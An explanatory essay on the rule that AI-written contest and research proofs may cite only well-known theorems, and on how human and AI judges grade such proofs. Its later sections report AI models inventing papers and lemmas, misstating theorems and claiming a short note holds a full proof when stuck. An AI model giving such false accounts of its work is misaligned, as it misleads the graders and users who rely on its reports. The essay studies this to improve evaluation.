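# Allowing only well-known theorems in AI-written proofs: the rule, its reasons and its limits as a check on rigour

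## What citing a theorem does in a proof

The well-known-theorem rule, an instruction in some evaluations of AI-written mathematics, lets a proof use an outside result without proving it only if the result is well known, which usually means that it has a name and a Wikipedia page. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) imposed the rule on six AI models and collected their solutions to contest problems for people to grade. The rule applies to the prover, meaning the model that writes the proof, for the benefit of the judge, the person or AI model that grades it. It restricts the common mathematical practice of relying on theorems one has not proved oneself.

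Most mathematics in journals, textbooks and contests consists of informal proofs. An informal proof is an argument in ordinary prose and formulas that leads from things the reader already accepts to the statement in question. The writer leaves out whatever the expected reader can supply, but depends on readers to check the argument, so they must be able to follow it and find it convincing. A formal proof is computer code in a language such as Lean. A small trusted program, called the kernel in Freer and Subramanian's *Lean* (2026), checks every step down to the axioms, including the proofs of the theorems the proof cites.

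The following informal proof shows that the factorial n!, the product 1 × 2 × … × n, is never a perfect square when n is greater than 1. By Bertrand's postulate, there is a prime p with n/2 < p ≤ n. Since 2p is larger than n, the only multiple of p among the numbers 1 to n is p itself, so p divides n! exactly once. Every prime factor of a perfect square occurs an even number of times, so n! is not a perfect square.

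When n = 10, n! is 3,628,800, or 2⁸ × 3⁴ × 5² × 7. The exponents of 2, 3 and 5 are even, so 10! fails to be a square only because 7 appears once. The postulate guarantees that for every n, some prime appears exactly once in the factorisation of n!.

A patient schoolchild can check everything in that argument except the sentence about Bertrand's postulate. The argument needs that sentence, since without it there is no p, but gives no reason to believe it. The postulate's own proof is several times longer than the argument it supports, and a reader who accepts the citation trusts that somebody else wrote that proof down correctly and that others checked it. Mathematicians build one such citation on another without much thought. Krasniqi (2026), in *The factorial separation conjecture*, needs the fact that n! is never a perfect power, calls it a "standard" consequence of Bertrand's postulate,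 and cites a reference instead of proving it. Anyone who cites Krasniqi's theorems will be trusting that reference and the proof of Bertrand's postulate, as well as Krasniqi's own proofs.

The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work needs, so mathematicians rely on people they know and journals they trust. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) considers the extreme case of someone who wants to use a little-known result only as a "black box", when its proof is long, published in an obscure journal and far from their own field.

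Writers disagree about how far the literature deserves this trust. Jaffe and Quinn (1993), in *Theoretical mathematics*, thought papers in refereed core journals "nearly always sound", but warned that even a small number of serious errors would force mathematicians to spend far more time checking published work. *Accepted proofs* (2023) argues that a proof ought to spare a competent mathematician from verifying each result she uses, but that peer review cannot really guarantee this. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recalls that Vladimir Voevodsky found a false lemma at the heart of one of his major papers long after it had appeared in print. Voevodsky's explanation was that nobody checks the hard technical arguments of a trusted author in detail. These views can be reconciled, because some results are checked much more than others. A preference for famous theorems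 starts from this difference, since lecturers and textbook writers go over such theorems again and again, while a technical lemma may have been checked by only one tired referee.

### Four checks on a citation

A reader has to check four things about a cited theorem: that it exists, that it is stated correctly, that its conditions hold where it is used, and that its own proof does not depend on the statement being proved.

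Checking that a cited theorem exists is nearly a formality for Bertrand's postulate, although the name is misleading because a postulate is normally an assumption. Joseph Bertrand conjectured the result in 1845, after testing it up to three million, and Pafnuty Chebyshev proved it in 1852. Before then, the factorial argument would have shown only that its conclusion holds if Bertrand was right. The check matters more with an AI prover, because models sometimes cite sources that do not exist.

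The wording of the theorem needs more care. *Proof of Bertrand's Postulate for n≥6* (Verma, 2014) states that for any real number x > 1 there is a prime p with x < p < 2x. Setting x = n/2 gives the prime that the factorial argument needs. A physics paper, *Nonresonant renormalization scheme for twist-2 operators in N=1 SUSY SU(N) Yang-Mills theory* (2025), states the postulate as the existence of a prime between x/2 + 1 and x for every real x ≥ 2. This is false at x = 4.5, because there is no prime between 3.25 and 4.5. The error does no harm in that paper, which applies the statement only to whole numbers, for which it is true. But anyone who copied the statement and applied it to a fraction would be relying on a false premise under the name of a well-known theorem.

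Small cases can fall outside a theorem's conditions. Verma's version requires x > 1, so with x = n/2 it covers only n ≥ 3. A careful writer checks n = 2 by hand (2! is 2, which is not a square). The claim fails for n = 1, since there is no prime between ½ and 1, and 1! is 1, which is a square.

Circularity is the hardest of the four to rule out from the page. The best-known short proof of Bertrand's postulate shows that (2m)!/(m!)² is too big to have no prime factor between m and 2m. Because factorials appear throughout that proof, a reader might suspect that it uses the fact that a factorial is not a square, but it needs only estimates of size. The concern is more serious if the proof instead cites the theorem that a product of two or more consecutive positive whole numbers is never a square. Since n! is such a product, that citation solves the problem in one line. But the factorial claim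 is a special case of the theorem, so the argument would be circular if the theorem's proof assumed the factorial case. Even if it didn't, the citation would leave nothing of the original problem to prove.

Some of these checks take much more work than others. If the theorem is famous, anyone with a search engine can confirm in a minute or two that it exists and is stated correctly. Reference works can't help much with checking that its conditions hold, because that depends on the proof at hand. To rule out circularity, the reader has to know roughly how the cited theorem is proved.

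### Correctness, rigour and verifiability

People tend to confuse three properties of a proof when they talk about citations. A proof is correct if its conclusion follows from its premises, rigorous if every step has a justification, and verifiable for a particular reader if that reader can confirm it with reasonable effort.

Philosophers have focused mostly on rigour. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) uses the name "Standard View" for the claim that an informal proof is rigorous if and only if someone could routinely translate it into a formal one. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) sets out Hamami's companion account of how mathematicians judge rigour, in which they break each inference into smaller ones until every one is an instance of a rule they accept.

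*A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) distinguishes two readings of "translate": a thin one, on which any formal derivation of the theorem will do, and a thick one, on which the derivation has to correspond to the reasoning of the particular informal proof. Only the thick reading is useful for grading. Suppose a prover writes "n! is obviously not a square" and stops. A formal derivation of that statement exists, so the answer passes on the thin reading even though the prover has proved nothing.

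Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a sixty-page argument that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine distinct square numbers. The reviewer predicted that it contained an error but did not look for it, and advised Fukui to rewrite the argument in Lean. Doing so exposed a gap. The manuscript had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of polynomials, but the proof needed them never to take square values. The first does not imply the second. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but it equals 1 at t = 0. The theorem may still be true, but the proof was not rigorous, and neither Fukui nor the reviewer had found the gap by reading it.

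On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, written with Anthropic's model Claude, and a four-page note. Within a day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof, so the proof is correct and rigorous in the strictest sense available. Dozens of people could rebuild it on their own computers, but none of them could read it through, and Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics around it. Whether a proof can be verified depends on who is checking and with what tools. The proof of Bertrand's postulate is easier to check by reading, since Verma offers versions that suit high school students.

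If the factorial argument cited Lemma 4 of an obscure preprint instead of Bertrand's postulate, and Lemma 4 were the same statement with a sound proof, the argument would be just as correct. It would also be just as rigorous, if a reference to a sound proof counts as a justification. The only difference is that the reader would need an afternoon with the preprint to check the citation instead of a minute's search, and the well-known-theorem rule is about that extra time.

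The rule uses a theorem's fame as a proxy for verifiability, because a judge can probably find the statement and conditions of a theorem quickly if it has a name and an encyclopedia page. Fame is also some evidence that the theorem is true, for the reason given above, but weaker evidence than one might hope. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found new AI results entering MathWorld, an online mathematical reference work, and cautioned that a listing there "does not establish how extensively its proof has been checked". *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023), writing about numerical scores for the importance of theorems, calls such proxies at best "another form of testimony". Fame is no evidence that a proof uses the theorem correctly, so a proof that cites only famous theorems may still be wrong or lack rigour.

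### How judges grade AI-written proofs

One of the two main formats for grading proofs uses the scale of the big contests, whole numbers from 0 to 7. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, used it on 435 AI solutions to 145 contest problems. Five experts did the grading, and an AI model drafted a marking scheme for each problem. For a problem on the roots of polynomials, the scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two for each of three further steps. The last step is a lemma that the prover can derive from either of two well-known results, Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule of signs. "Merely stating theorems" earns nothing, so under this scheme a citation earns points only if the prover applies the theorem.

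The other format is a verdict of correct or incorrect. Dekoninck and colleagues chose it for their 5,062 proofs and told their judges to pass any solution that would earn at least 5 of 7 marks. Two judges read about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability p, two judges agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which puts p at about 5%. The true error rate is probably higher. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and the other judge may well miss a subtle error too, which would count as agreement.

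Time is short in either format. Thirteen judges, former olympiad contestants or finalists in national selection, graded the corpus in four weeks, or roughly fourteen proofs per judge per day, including weekends. Dekoninck and colleagues say that judges could not reasonably spend hours on each problem. Checking a proof in research mathematics can take much longer. Fukui recounts how referees worked for years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and ended up "99% certain" that it was correct.

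AI judges are quicker still. When Dekoninck and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 292 proofs, it matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time, and 90.8% when they took the majority of five runs. Giving it a reference solution made no difference, but such help matters more when the judge marks on the 0–7 scale. Ma and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 missed the expert mark by 1.68 points on average when it saw only the problem and the proof, and by 0.96 when it also had a reference solution and the marking scheme. Much of that gain probably comes from knowing how many marks each step is worth, which a yes-or-no verdict does not require. Instructions to the judge also vary. The grading prompt in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) asks for a whole mark and a list of specific errors, while one in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*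 (2025) supplies a marking scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script". Most of these models date from 2025, and newer ones should do better. Still, without a scheme or a reference solution, all six models that Ma and colleagues tried were too generous, and generous judges are the most likely to accept a confident citation.

A judge with half an hour can look up Bertrand's postulate, but cannot work through a forty-page paper to check its Lemma 4 or search for a paper that may not exist. The well-known-theorem rule forbids citations of such papers. The factorial example is not enough to show whether the rule is worth having. That depends on how the instructions word it, how often and in what ways provers misuse references, which theorems count as well known, how much can still be wrong in a proof that obeys the rule, and how much sound mathematics the rule excludes. It also depends on what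 provers learn to do when training rewards them for obeying the rule, and on whether evaluations that allow citations of the research literature have found a better way to check them.

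## What the grading instructions say

The Open Proof Corpus, by Dekoninck and colleagues, gave one version of the well-known-theorem rule to the models that produced the proofs and another to the people who graded them. A proof can break the first version and still satisfy the second. Later evaluations copied much of the wording.

### The corpus and its judges

The corpus contains 5,062 proofs for 1,010 contest problems, about 84% of them at high-school level and the rest from undergraduate competitions. The best model solved 92% of the problems from the Irish olympiad final, but only 18% of those from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. Dekoninck and colleagues wanted problems that models would solve about half the time, and added harder ones when early success rates were too high. In the end, 43% of the proofs were correct.

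Six models, all now old, wrote the proofs: OpenAI's o4-mini (1,615) and o3 (892), Qwen3-235B (890), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (878), xAI's Grok 3 mini (461) and DeepSeek-R1 (326). DeepSeek-R1 replaced Grok partway through.

People had to read the proofs because the alternatives were poor in mid-2025. A correct final answer didn't reliably indicate a correct proof. On one set of problems, only 59.5% of the o3 solutions that reached the right answer contained a correct proof. A formal proof needs no human judge, but the best formal model in the comparison solved less than 19% of problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of a sample of those problems in ordinary prose. Formal proving was improving quickly, though, and Seed-Prover, a private AI agent, reached 50% later that year.

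At an hour per proof, each of the thirteen judges would have had to work fifteen hours a day, every day, for four weeks. Errors were often hard to spot, and judges usually had to find them unaided because the models rarely reported failing to solve a problem. In *How to Use the Grading Tool*, its instruction page for judges, the Sofia institute INSAIT, which helped to build the corpus, discouraged annotations unless they were quick and useful, because the aim was to cover "as many problems as possible".

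Judges saw an official solution where one existed, and they could skip a proof that was too difficult or tedious for them to grade. After the first several hundred proofs, o4-mini began to supply a short summary of each proof and a list of up to four possible faults, without a verdict. One category of fault was "Citing Non-Standard Works or Theorems", and o4-mini was instructed to flag such citations even if they seemed justified. A judge might therefore see a list of doubtful references before reading the proof. The judges reported that the summaries made them faster and more accurate. Dekoninck and colleagues also checked whether human verdicts moved closer to o4-mini's own after the summaries were introduced, and found no significant change.

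Judges marked fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain. Their 90.4% agreement is good for human grading on this scale, but *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* argues that the verdicts are too noisy for testing strong AI judges, since OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B already matched 87.67% of them. The same study found that a crude rule matched 65% of the verdicts, more than GPT-4.1 did, without checking any citations. The rule fails every proof about a "triangle" and passes any other proof only if it contains a row of three hyphens. It worked because models were bad at geometry and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separated sections with hyphens.

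### The prover's version

Each model received the same list of guidelines with every problem. The guideline on outside results begins by permitting general theorems and lemmas, "but only if they are well-known". The guidelines don't define "well-known", and what counts depends on the reader. For example, Olympiad contestants know that a − b divides P(a) − P(b) for any polynomial P with whole-number coefficients and any two different whole numbers a and b, but few other people do.

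As a rule of thumb, the prover may use any named result that is "famous enough to have a Wikipedia page or something similar". The rule does not settle the status of other results. For example, the fact about polynomials has no usual name, but a prover could still argue that it is well known. "Something similar" is also vague, since it could mean another encyclopedia, a textbook or a handout for olympiad training.

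The next sentence sets a different standard, based on the level at which people learn a result. It forbids anything from research papers that students would not meet at school or in "low-level bachelor courses". This limit suits the corpus because the problems come from school and undergraduate contests, whose setters normally have an elementary solution in mind, so a prover rarely needs research mathematics. It also suits the human judges, some of whom were not qualified to grade even the undergraduate problems. AI judges can have trouble with undergraduate problems too. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 85.4% of the human verdicts on the main test set but only 70.9% on undergraduate Putnam proofs, though o4-mini did equally well on both.

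Any use of a forbidden result "will immediately give you a zero grade". The corpus has only two verdicts, so a zero is recorded as a fail, but the penalty makes this offence much more serious than an ordinary slip. A proof that overlooks an easily settled special case loses one mark out of seven and can still pass, while one that relies on a true theorem from an advanced course gets nothing, even if it applies the theorem perfectly.

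A separate guideline requires the proof to be self-contained. In practice this probably means that the prover must write out everything except the proofs of permitted theorems. Taken literally, the guideline would rule out every citation, including the ones just permitted. A more sensible reading is that somebody with the stated background (school and the first part of a mathematics degree) should be able to check the proof without other sources. Even this does not quite fit the rule of thumb, because such a reader would need to look up many of the theorems that have Wikipedia pages.

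The last guideline instructs the prover to admit when it is unsure of a step or cannot prove an intermediate result, which gives it an honest alternative to inventing a citation. In more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, the models stated that they could not solve the problem only 114 times, and o3 accounted for all but five of those. The guideline describes admitting doubt as "much preferable" to making a false claim, but the grading criteria give no credit for it, so a solution with an admitted gap fails just as one with a false claim does.

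The guidelines omit some rules that a mathematician might expect. They do not require the prover to state a cited theorem in full or to show that its conditions hold, except through the general demand to explain every step carefully. They also do not forbid citing a theorem that immediately gives the result to be proved. If the task is to show that n! is not a square for n > 1, only the limit on advanced results rules out a one-line proof that cites such a theorem.

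### The judge's version

INSAIT gave the judges a shorter test. They were to fail a proof that cites a "non-existing or unpopular source/Theorem" which they could not find immediately by searching online. They were to accept any theorem that they could find immediately and that has a Wikipedia article, whether or not it is taught in school or university courses.

This test saves the judge a good deal of work, because a failed search takes a minute, while establishing that a paper does not exist would mean searching everywhere. The judge does not have to decide whether a theorem is invented or merely obscure, since the test treats both alike. The drawback is that a prover that correctly cites a little-known lemma fails in the same way as one that makes a lemma up, and the verdict does not show which happened.

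The grading instructions list bad citations with three other grounds for failing a proof outright: calling a step trivial when it is not, leaving out heavy algebra, and generalising from a pattern without proof. Read literally, the citation test applies to every citation, even one in a closing remark that the proof does not need. A reasonable judge would presumably overlook a bad citation there, but the instructions do not specify whether the proof has to depend on the citation.

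INSAIT's instructions also cover judges who do not know a theorem used in a proof. Judges could hand a proof to a colleague if, for example, the problem needed a careful understanding of limits and continuity that they lacked and would take too long to acquire. Not knowing a well-known theorem was a bad reason to hand over the proof if the judge had not looked the theorem up on Google or Wikipedia. Judges therefore had to spend a few minutes finding out what a theorem states, but did not have to learn a new subject. Looking up the theorem covers the first two of the four checks on a citation, that the theorem exists and that the prover has stated it correctly. Judges had to read the proof to check that the theorem's conditions were met, and the page has no advice about circularity.

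### Where the two versions disagree

Suppose a contest asks for all positive whole numbers m and n such that 3ᵐ − 2ⁿ = 1. A correct and complete proof can use Mihăilescu's theorem, proved in 2002, which states that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive perfect powers. A perfect power is a positive whole number raised to an exponent of at least 2. If m and n are both at least 2, the theorem allows only 9 − 8 = 1, so m = 2 and n = 3. If either is 1, substituting it into the equation shows that the other is 1 too.

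The theorem has a name and a Wikipedia article, so it satisfies the prover's rule of thumb. But it also comes from a research paper and is far more advanced than an early university course, so a proof that uses it could get a zero under the next sentence of the same guideline. A judge following the other version would quickly find the article and pass the proof.

The versions differ on other kinds of result as well:

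| Cited result | Prover's version | Judge's version |
|---|---|---|
| Named, elementary, with a Wikipedia article (Rolle's theorem) | Permits it | Permits it |
| Named, advanced, with a Wikipedia article (Mihăilescu's theorem) | Permits it by the rule of thumb, then threatens a zero | Permits it |
| Named, elementary, easy to find online, but without a Wikipedia article | Permits it if the page found is "something similar" | Leaves it to the judge |
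| Unnamed lemma from a research paper | Threatens a zero | Fails the proof if a quick search finds nothing, and otherwise leaves it to the judge |
| Invented theorem | Excludes it, since it cannot be well known | Fails the proof |

The instructions for o4-mini's fault lists support the judges' view. They describe a suspicious citation as one that is not well known or not typically taught at the early levels, and add that such theorems "are only allowed if they are well known". On that reading, a well-known theorem is allowed even if it is difficult, so Mihăilescu's theorem is acceptable.

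AI judges had a harder time because their prompt contained both versions. It first quotes the prover's guidelines, including the zero grade, to show what the prover had read. The grading criteria come next and permit any easily found theorem with an article. They refer back to the prover's guidelines on skipped steps but not on citations, so it is unclear which version of the citation rule takes precedence. The criteria appear under a heading about how to grade, which favours passing the Mihăilescu proof, but an AI judge could defend a fail by pointing to the earlier guidelines.

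Dekoninck and colleagues do not explain the difference. It may be deliberate, since a strict instruction to the prover encourages the use of results that any judge will recognise, and a lenient instruction to judges keeps them from failing sound proofs for citing a theorem outside the usual syllabus. But the combination slightly disadvantages models that follow the strict instruction. They have to find an elementary argument instead of citing Mihăilescu's theorem, while a model that cites it anyway passes. The disadvantage is probably small on contest problems, where elementary arguments usually exist.

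### How later evaluations reused the wording

The rule was new to this group when it built the corpus. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared three months earlier, tested models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The prompt asked for a thorough answer with all the steps and warned that merely stating the result would not be enough, but it gave no instruction about citations. Four judges classified the first error in each solution as one of logic, assumption, creativity or calculation, with no category for bad references. Yet they kept noticing that Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that do not exist. All five people who wrote the corpus paper had also worked on this study, and the rule looks like a response to the invented citations, although neither paper states this.

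The wording next appeared in *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026), first released in October 2025, which tests whether models will try to prove false statements. *BrokenMath* altered 501 contest problems so that each asked for a proof of something untrue. Its prompt keeps the permission, the rule of thumb and the limit on advanced results, but drops the zero grade and the reference to human judges, with only the instruction that forbidden results "should not be used". The main AI judge had only to decide whether the prover had noticed that the statement was false, and its instructions do not mention citations, so the rule was not enforced for that measurement.

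Petrov and colleagues also had an AI judge choose the better of two proofs. Its prompt still quoted the old threat of a zero grade as part of the prover's instructions, although none of the solver prompts printed alongside it contains that threat. The judge may therefore have applied a stricter rule than the prover had been given and marked down proofs for using advanced theorems. To grade proofs of the unaltered problems, Petrov and colleagues used a small model that Dekoninck and colleagues had trained on the corpus verdicts. A model trained on judges' decisions can pick up their treatment of citations, so a grading rule can also spread through training.

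The study of generative verifiers, from NVIDIA, the University of British Columbia and a Serbian AI institute, followed in November 2025. It reused the prover's guidelines unchanged and altered only the output format of the AI judge's prompt, so it kept both versions of the rule and the disagreement between them. The study also compared this judge's prompt with two others that have no clause about citations. One was a general prompt for checking solutions step by step. The other came from a system for solving olympiad problems and contained the instruction to pass a proof "only if every step is rigorously justified".

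The comparison used 204 proofs from 2025 contests and, in one set of runs, GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. With the corpus prompt, 46% of the proofs that the judge passed were correct, and it passed 99% of the correct ones. With the general prompt, the figures were 42% and 95%. With the olympiad prompt, 94% of the passed proofs were correct, but the judge passed only 45% of the correct ones. The olympiad prompt was thus the strictest of the three, and it had no citation rule. This shows that the rule is a small part of what makes a judge strict, but not that it is useless, because the prompts also differ in length, tone and nearly every criterion.

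By 2026 the wording had become a standard part of the group's prompts. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) compares the style of correct proofs on 382 problems, including how concise they are and how much calculation they need. Its standard prompt again includes the rule without the zero grade. Its check for completeness uses a new, looser standard, under which each step must follow from the problem, an earlier step or "a standard mathematical fact". The fact doesn't need a name, a Wikipedia page or a place in the syllabus. Yet when Petrov and colleagues tested this check against GPT-5.4 on 200 solutions, GPT-5.4's prompt still included the zero grade.

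In one experiment in that study, Petrov and colleagues tested whether models could write more sophisticated proofs on request. They added a line inviting "a specialized theorem" or a clever reformulation to an otherwise unchanged prompt. This line conflicted with the rule, because the prover had to prefer specialised theorems while avoiding results from papers beyond an early university course. Fairly few theorems meet both demands. Examples are named results that olympiad contestants learn and most undergraduates do not need.

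None of these papers reports how many proofs failed because of a citation. Readers could count them for the corpus, since the data are public and the judges had to give a written reason for every verdict. No experiment has the same models attempt the same problems with and without the rule. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt, such as telling the prover to look for errors in the problem, but kept the rule in every version they printed. In the later study of proof style, one prompt that demands very concise proofs omits the rule. That prompt also drops the guidelines on skipped calculations, self-containment and admitting doubt, so any change in the proofs could have several causes.

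Without such a count or experiment, nobody can tell from these papers how often the rule changed a verdict, or whether it made provers cite more carefully. It did not prevent all bad citations, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly invoked the same olympiad geometry problem in more than 15 of its solutions for the corpus.

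## How AI-written proofs misuse references

Gemini 2.5 Pro kept citing G8, a geometry problem about proving that three points lie on a line, from the 2004 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Dekoninck and colleagues found that the problems Gemini was solving often had nothing to do with geometry. Gemini consistently cited G8 where it appeared to be stuck, and no other model did this.

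One of these solutions was to a problem from the 2018 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants C₁ to Cₙ stand in a queue, in an order the jury chooses. Every minute the jury names a number i. If at least i people are in front of Cᵢ, she pays the jury one euro and moves forward exactly i places. Otherwise the process ends. The task is to prove that the process always ends and to find the most money the jury can collect.

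Gemini compared the places each contestant gains by moving with the places she loses when others pass her. The comparison seems to be for a series of moves that returns the queue to its original order, so that gains and losses cancel. Gemini wrote one equation for each contestant and another for the totals, but the last is just the sum of the others. Gemini wrote that the result "is an identity and does not help by itself".

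The proof then cited "the argument from the ISL 2004 G8 solution notes" and introduced two sums. The first adds everyone's positions and is always n(n + 1)/2, so it gives no information about the moves. The second adds the products of each contestant's position and her number. It rises by 2 when C₁ passes C₃ and falls by 2 when C₃ passes C₁, C₂ and C₄. Because it can both rise and fall, it does not show that the process ends.

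The missing argument is short and needs no reference. When Cᵢ moves, she passes i people, of whom at most i − 1 have smaller numbers than hers, so she passes at least one person with a larger number. Nobody with a larger number can get back in front of her except by moving. At most n − i such people are ahead of her at the start, so Cᵢ can move at most n − i times, plus once for every move that people with larger numbers make. Cₙ can never move, because she has at most n − 1 people in front of her. It follows that Cₙ₋₁ moves at most once, Cₙ₋₂ at most three times, and Cᵢ at most 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ − 1 times. The process therefore ends, and the jury collects at most 2ⁿ − n − 1 euros. (A separate construction shows that it can collect that much.)

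A judge could find G8 online in a minute and see that it has nothing to do with queues, but other bad references take much longer to expose.

### Sources and lemmas that do not exist

Some of the best-documented cases come from research mathematics. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research before releasing their full proofs. On 4 and 5 February 2026, they put the questions to Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, using one prompt that left the models free to search the web and another that told them not to. Both prompts asked for the standards of rigour and scholarship "that prevail in the mathematical literature". The mathematician who set each question then commented on the best answers to it.

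Andrew Blumberg's question was about the slice filtration, a way of dividing certain objects with symmetry into layers. In one run, a model invented a paper and credited the result to it. In several others, models cited nonexistent lemmas and attributed them to Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, the mathematicians who made the slice filtration famous. Blumberg does not give the number of runs, so these cases show that leading models did this in early 2026 but not how often.

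An invented paper is usually the easiest bad reference to catch, because a judge can search for its title. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran automatic searches for 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. The first search matched 95.1% of the references, and further rounds of cleaning and searching left 1.54% for a final check in Google Scholar. Databases miss some real items, so they counted only failures above the rate from before chatbots became common. They estimated that in August 2025, 0.39% of references in new papers on the preprint server arXiv were invented. That figure covers papers that scientists posted after whatever checking they did, and the rate in unedited AI output is probably much higher.

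The check is easy, but readers often skip it. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. A familiar author's name doesn't show that a reference is real either. Real authors whose names were attached to invented titles had on average 68.8% more publications than authors named in comparable real references.

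The lemmas credited to Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel are harder to catch, because a search for the authors or the paper succeeds. The judge has to open the paper and look for the lemma, which is quick if the prover gives a lemma number. Otherwise, the judge must read enough to be sure that the result isn't there in different wording, and Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel's best-known paper is more than 250 pages long.

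Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think made both kinds of error in a 2025 test that Google commissioned from the research group Epoch AI, which kept editorial control. For Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili discussed eight problems from his own research with the model. In six cases, the model cited work that did not exist or did not contain the claimed results, although it could search the web. Ivanisvili concluded that a user would have to check its references by hand every time. He tried GPT-5 Pro on the same problems and found that its references were substantially better.

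The figure of six out of eight comes from one mathematician's conversations with a model that is now old. Many of these were long exchanges about open problems or summaries of papers, so the figure is not an error rate for finished proofs. The conversations do show how much spotting a false attribution depends on the reader. In one, Deep Think credited two of Ivanisvili's own collaborators with a counterexample to a conjecture. He easily recognised this as false, but another judge would have had to search through both collaborators' papers.

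### Misstated theorems and references that repeat the problem

A reference can also fail because the theorem is not true as the prover states it. Paul Nelson, one of the mathematicians behind *First Proof*, set a question in representation theory. Like Nelson's own solution, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro's best attempt reduced the problem to finding a function for which a certain integral is not zero. ChatGPT looked for a function that would make the integrand (the expression under the integral sign) constant wherever it is not zero, since such an integral cannot vanish. To show that such a function exists, it cited a "standard Howe-vector existence result".

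The result ChatGPT described never holds, because it requires the function to be zero in places where a basic symmetry of all such functions rules this out. Nelson found the error by looking for the first statement about where the function is zero that was stronger than what is true in general. The simplest case, n = 1, already shows that the strategy fails, because the integral is then a Gauss sum, a classical sum whose terms normally differ. But only an expert would think of that test. A judge from another field who searched for "Howe vector" would find real papers on the subject and might well check no further.

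Some proofs apply a textbook theorem to cases where it is false. Several attempts at Shmuel Weinberger's question in topology relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the overall shape of a space. Under this rule, a space that covers another one twice over has twice its Euler characteristic. This is true for spaces built from finitely many pieces, but the proofs applied it to infinite ones. Weinberger describes an infinite space that has the same Euler characteristic as its double cover, 1, so the rule would give 1 = 2 × 1. To catch the error, a judge has to work out whether the spaces in the proof are built from finitely many pieces.

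Automatic checks don't help with this. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines eight proofs that a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote for three of the *First Proof* questions. All eight failed. One proof cites a real theorem of Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika about a type of integral, but Nelson's question adds a twist to the integral that the theorem does not cover. The checking program accepted the reference because it tested only whether a matching source existed. Its matching was also lenient, and it once accepted a citation of these three authors because it found a paper on gravitational waves by someone who shared part of a surname with one of them.

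Finally, a reference can repeat the problem instead of helping to solve it. Martin Hairer asked whether a certain probability measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to its shifted version, meaning that the same events have probability zero under both. The two measures are not equivalent. Hairer had already posted a note on his homepage with a very short sketch of the proof. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro quoted the note and claimed that it contained a detailed proof.

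That reference would pass a quick check, since the note exists and its author is a leading authority. But the prover's task was to supply the proof, and the note only outlines one. The judge needs to compare the cited result with the problem, which takes a minute, and then read the source to see what it proves. Reading this short note was quick, but reading a long paper could take days. In other runs, the model reached the opposite answer, which is wrong, from a false premise it stated without proof.

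### References in place of arguments

Deep Think's attempts at a hard problem from the 2024 IMO show how an invented reference can replace the decisive step. The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for a function f in a class defined in the problem as "aquaesulian". The answer is 2. Deep Think failed all ten times Epoch AI posed the problem. In nine attempts it answered 1, claiming that f(r) + f(−r) is always 0.

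Deep Think often made up citations to support false properties of these functions, such as f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), which would make the problem easy. Setting x = r and y = −r gives f(r) + f(−r) = f(0), and f(0) is 0, so the sum would have only one value. In the tenth attempt, Deep Think found a function for which the sum takes two values. It still had to prove that there are never more than two, which is the harder half of the problem. Instead it made up a slightly different result and wrote that it could only assume this was enough.

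These inventions were easier to catch than most because the problem's setters coined the word "aquaesulian" from the Roman name for Bath, where the contest took place. No earlier paper could contain a theorem about functions of that name.

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, describe the same pattern in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often cited nonexistent theorems when it could not find a valid proof. They saw this less often at the 2025 IMO than at that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. This may be partly because the model wrote 32 attempts for each IMO answer and graders saw only the one it picked in a knockout tournament, which may have removed some of the worst inventions. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, also describes models inventing plausible papers when no textbook method fitted a problem.

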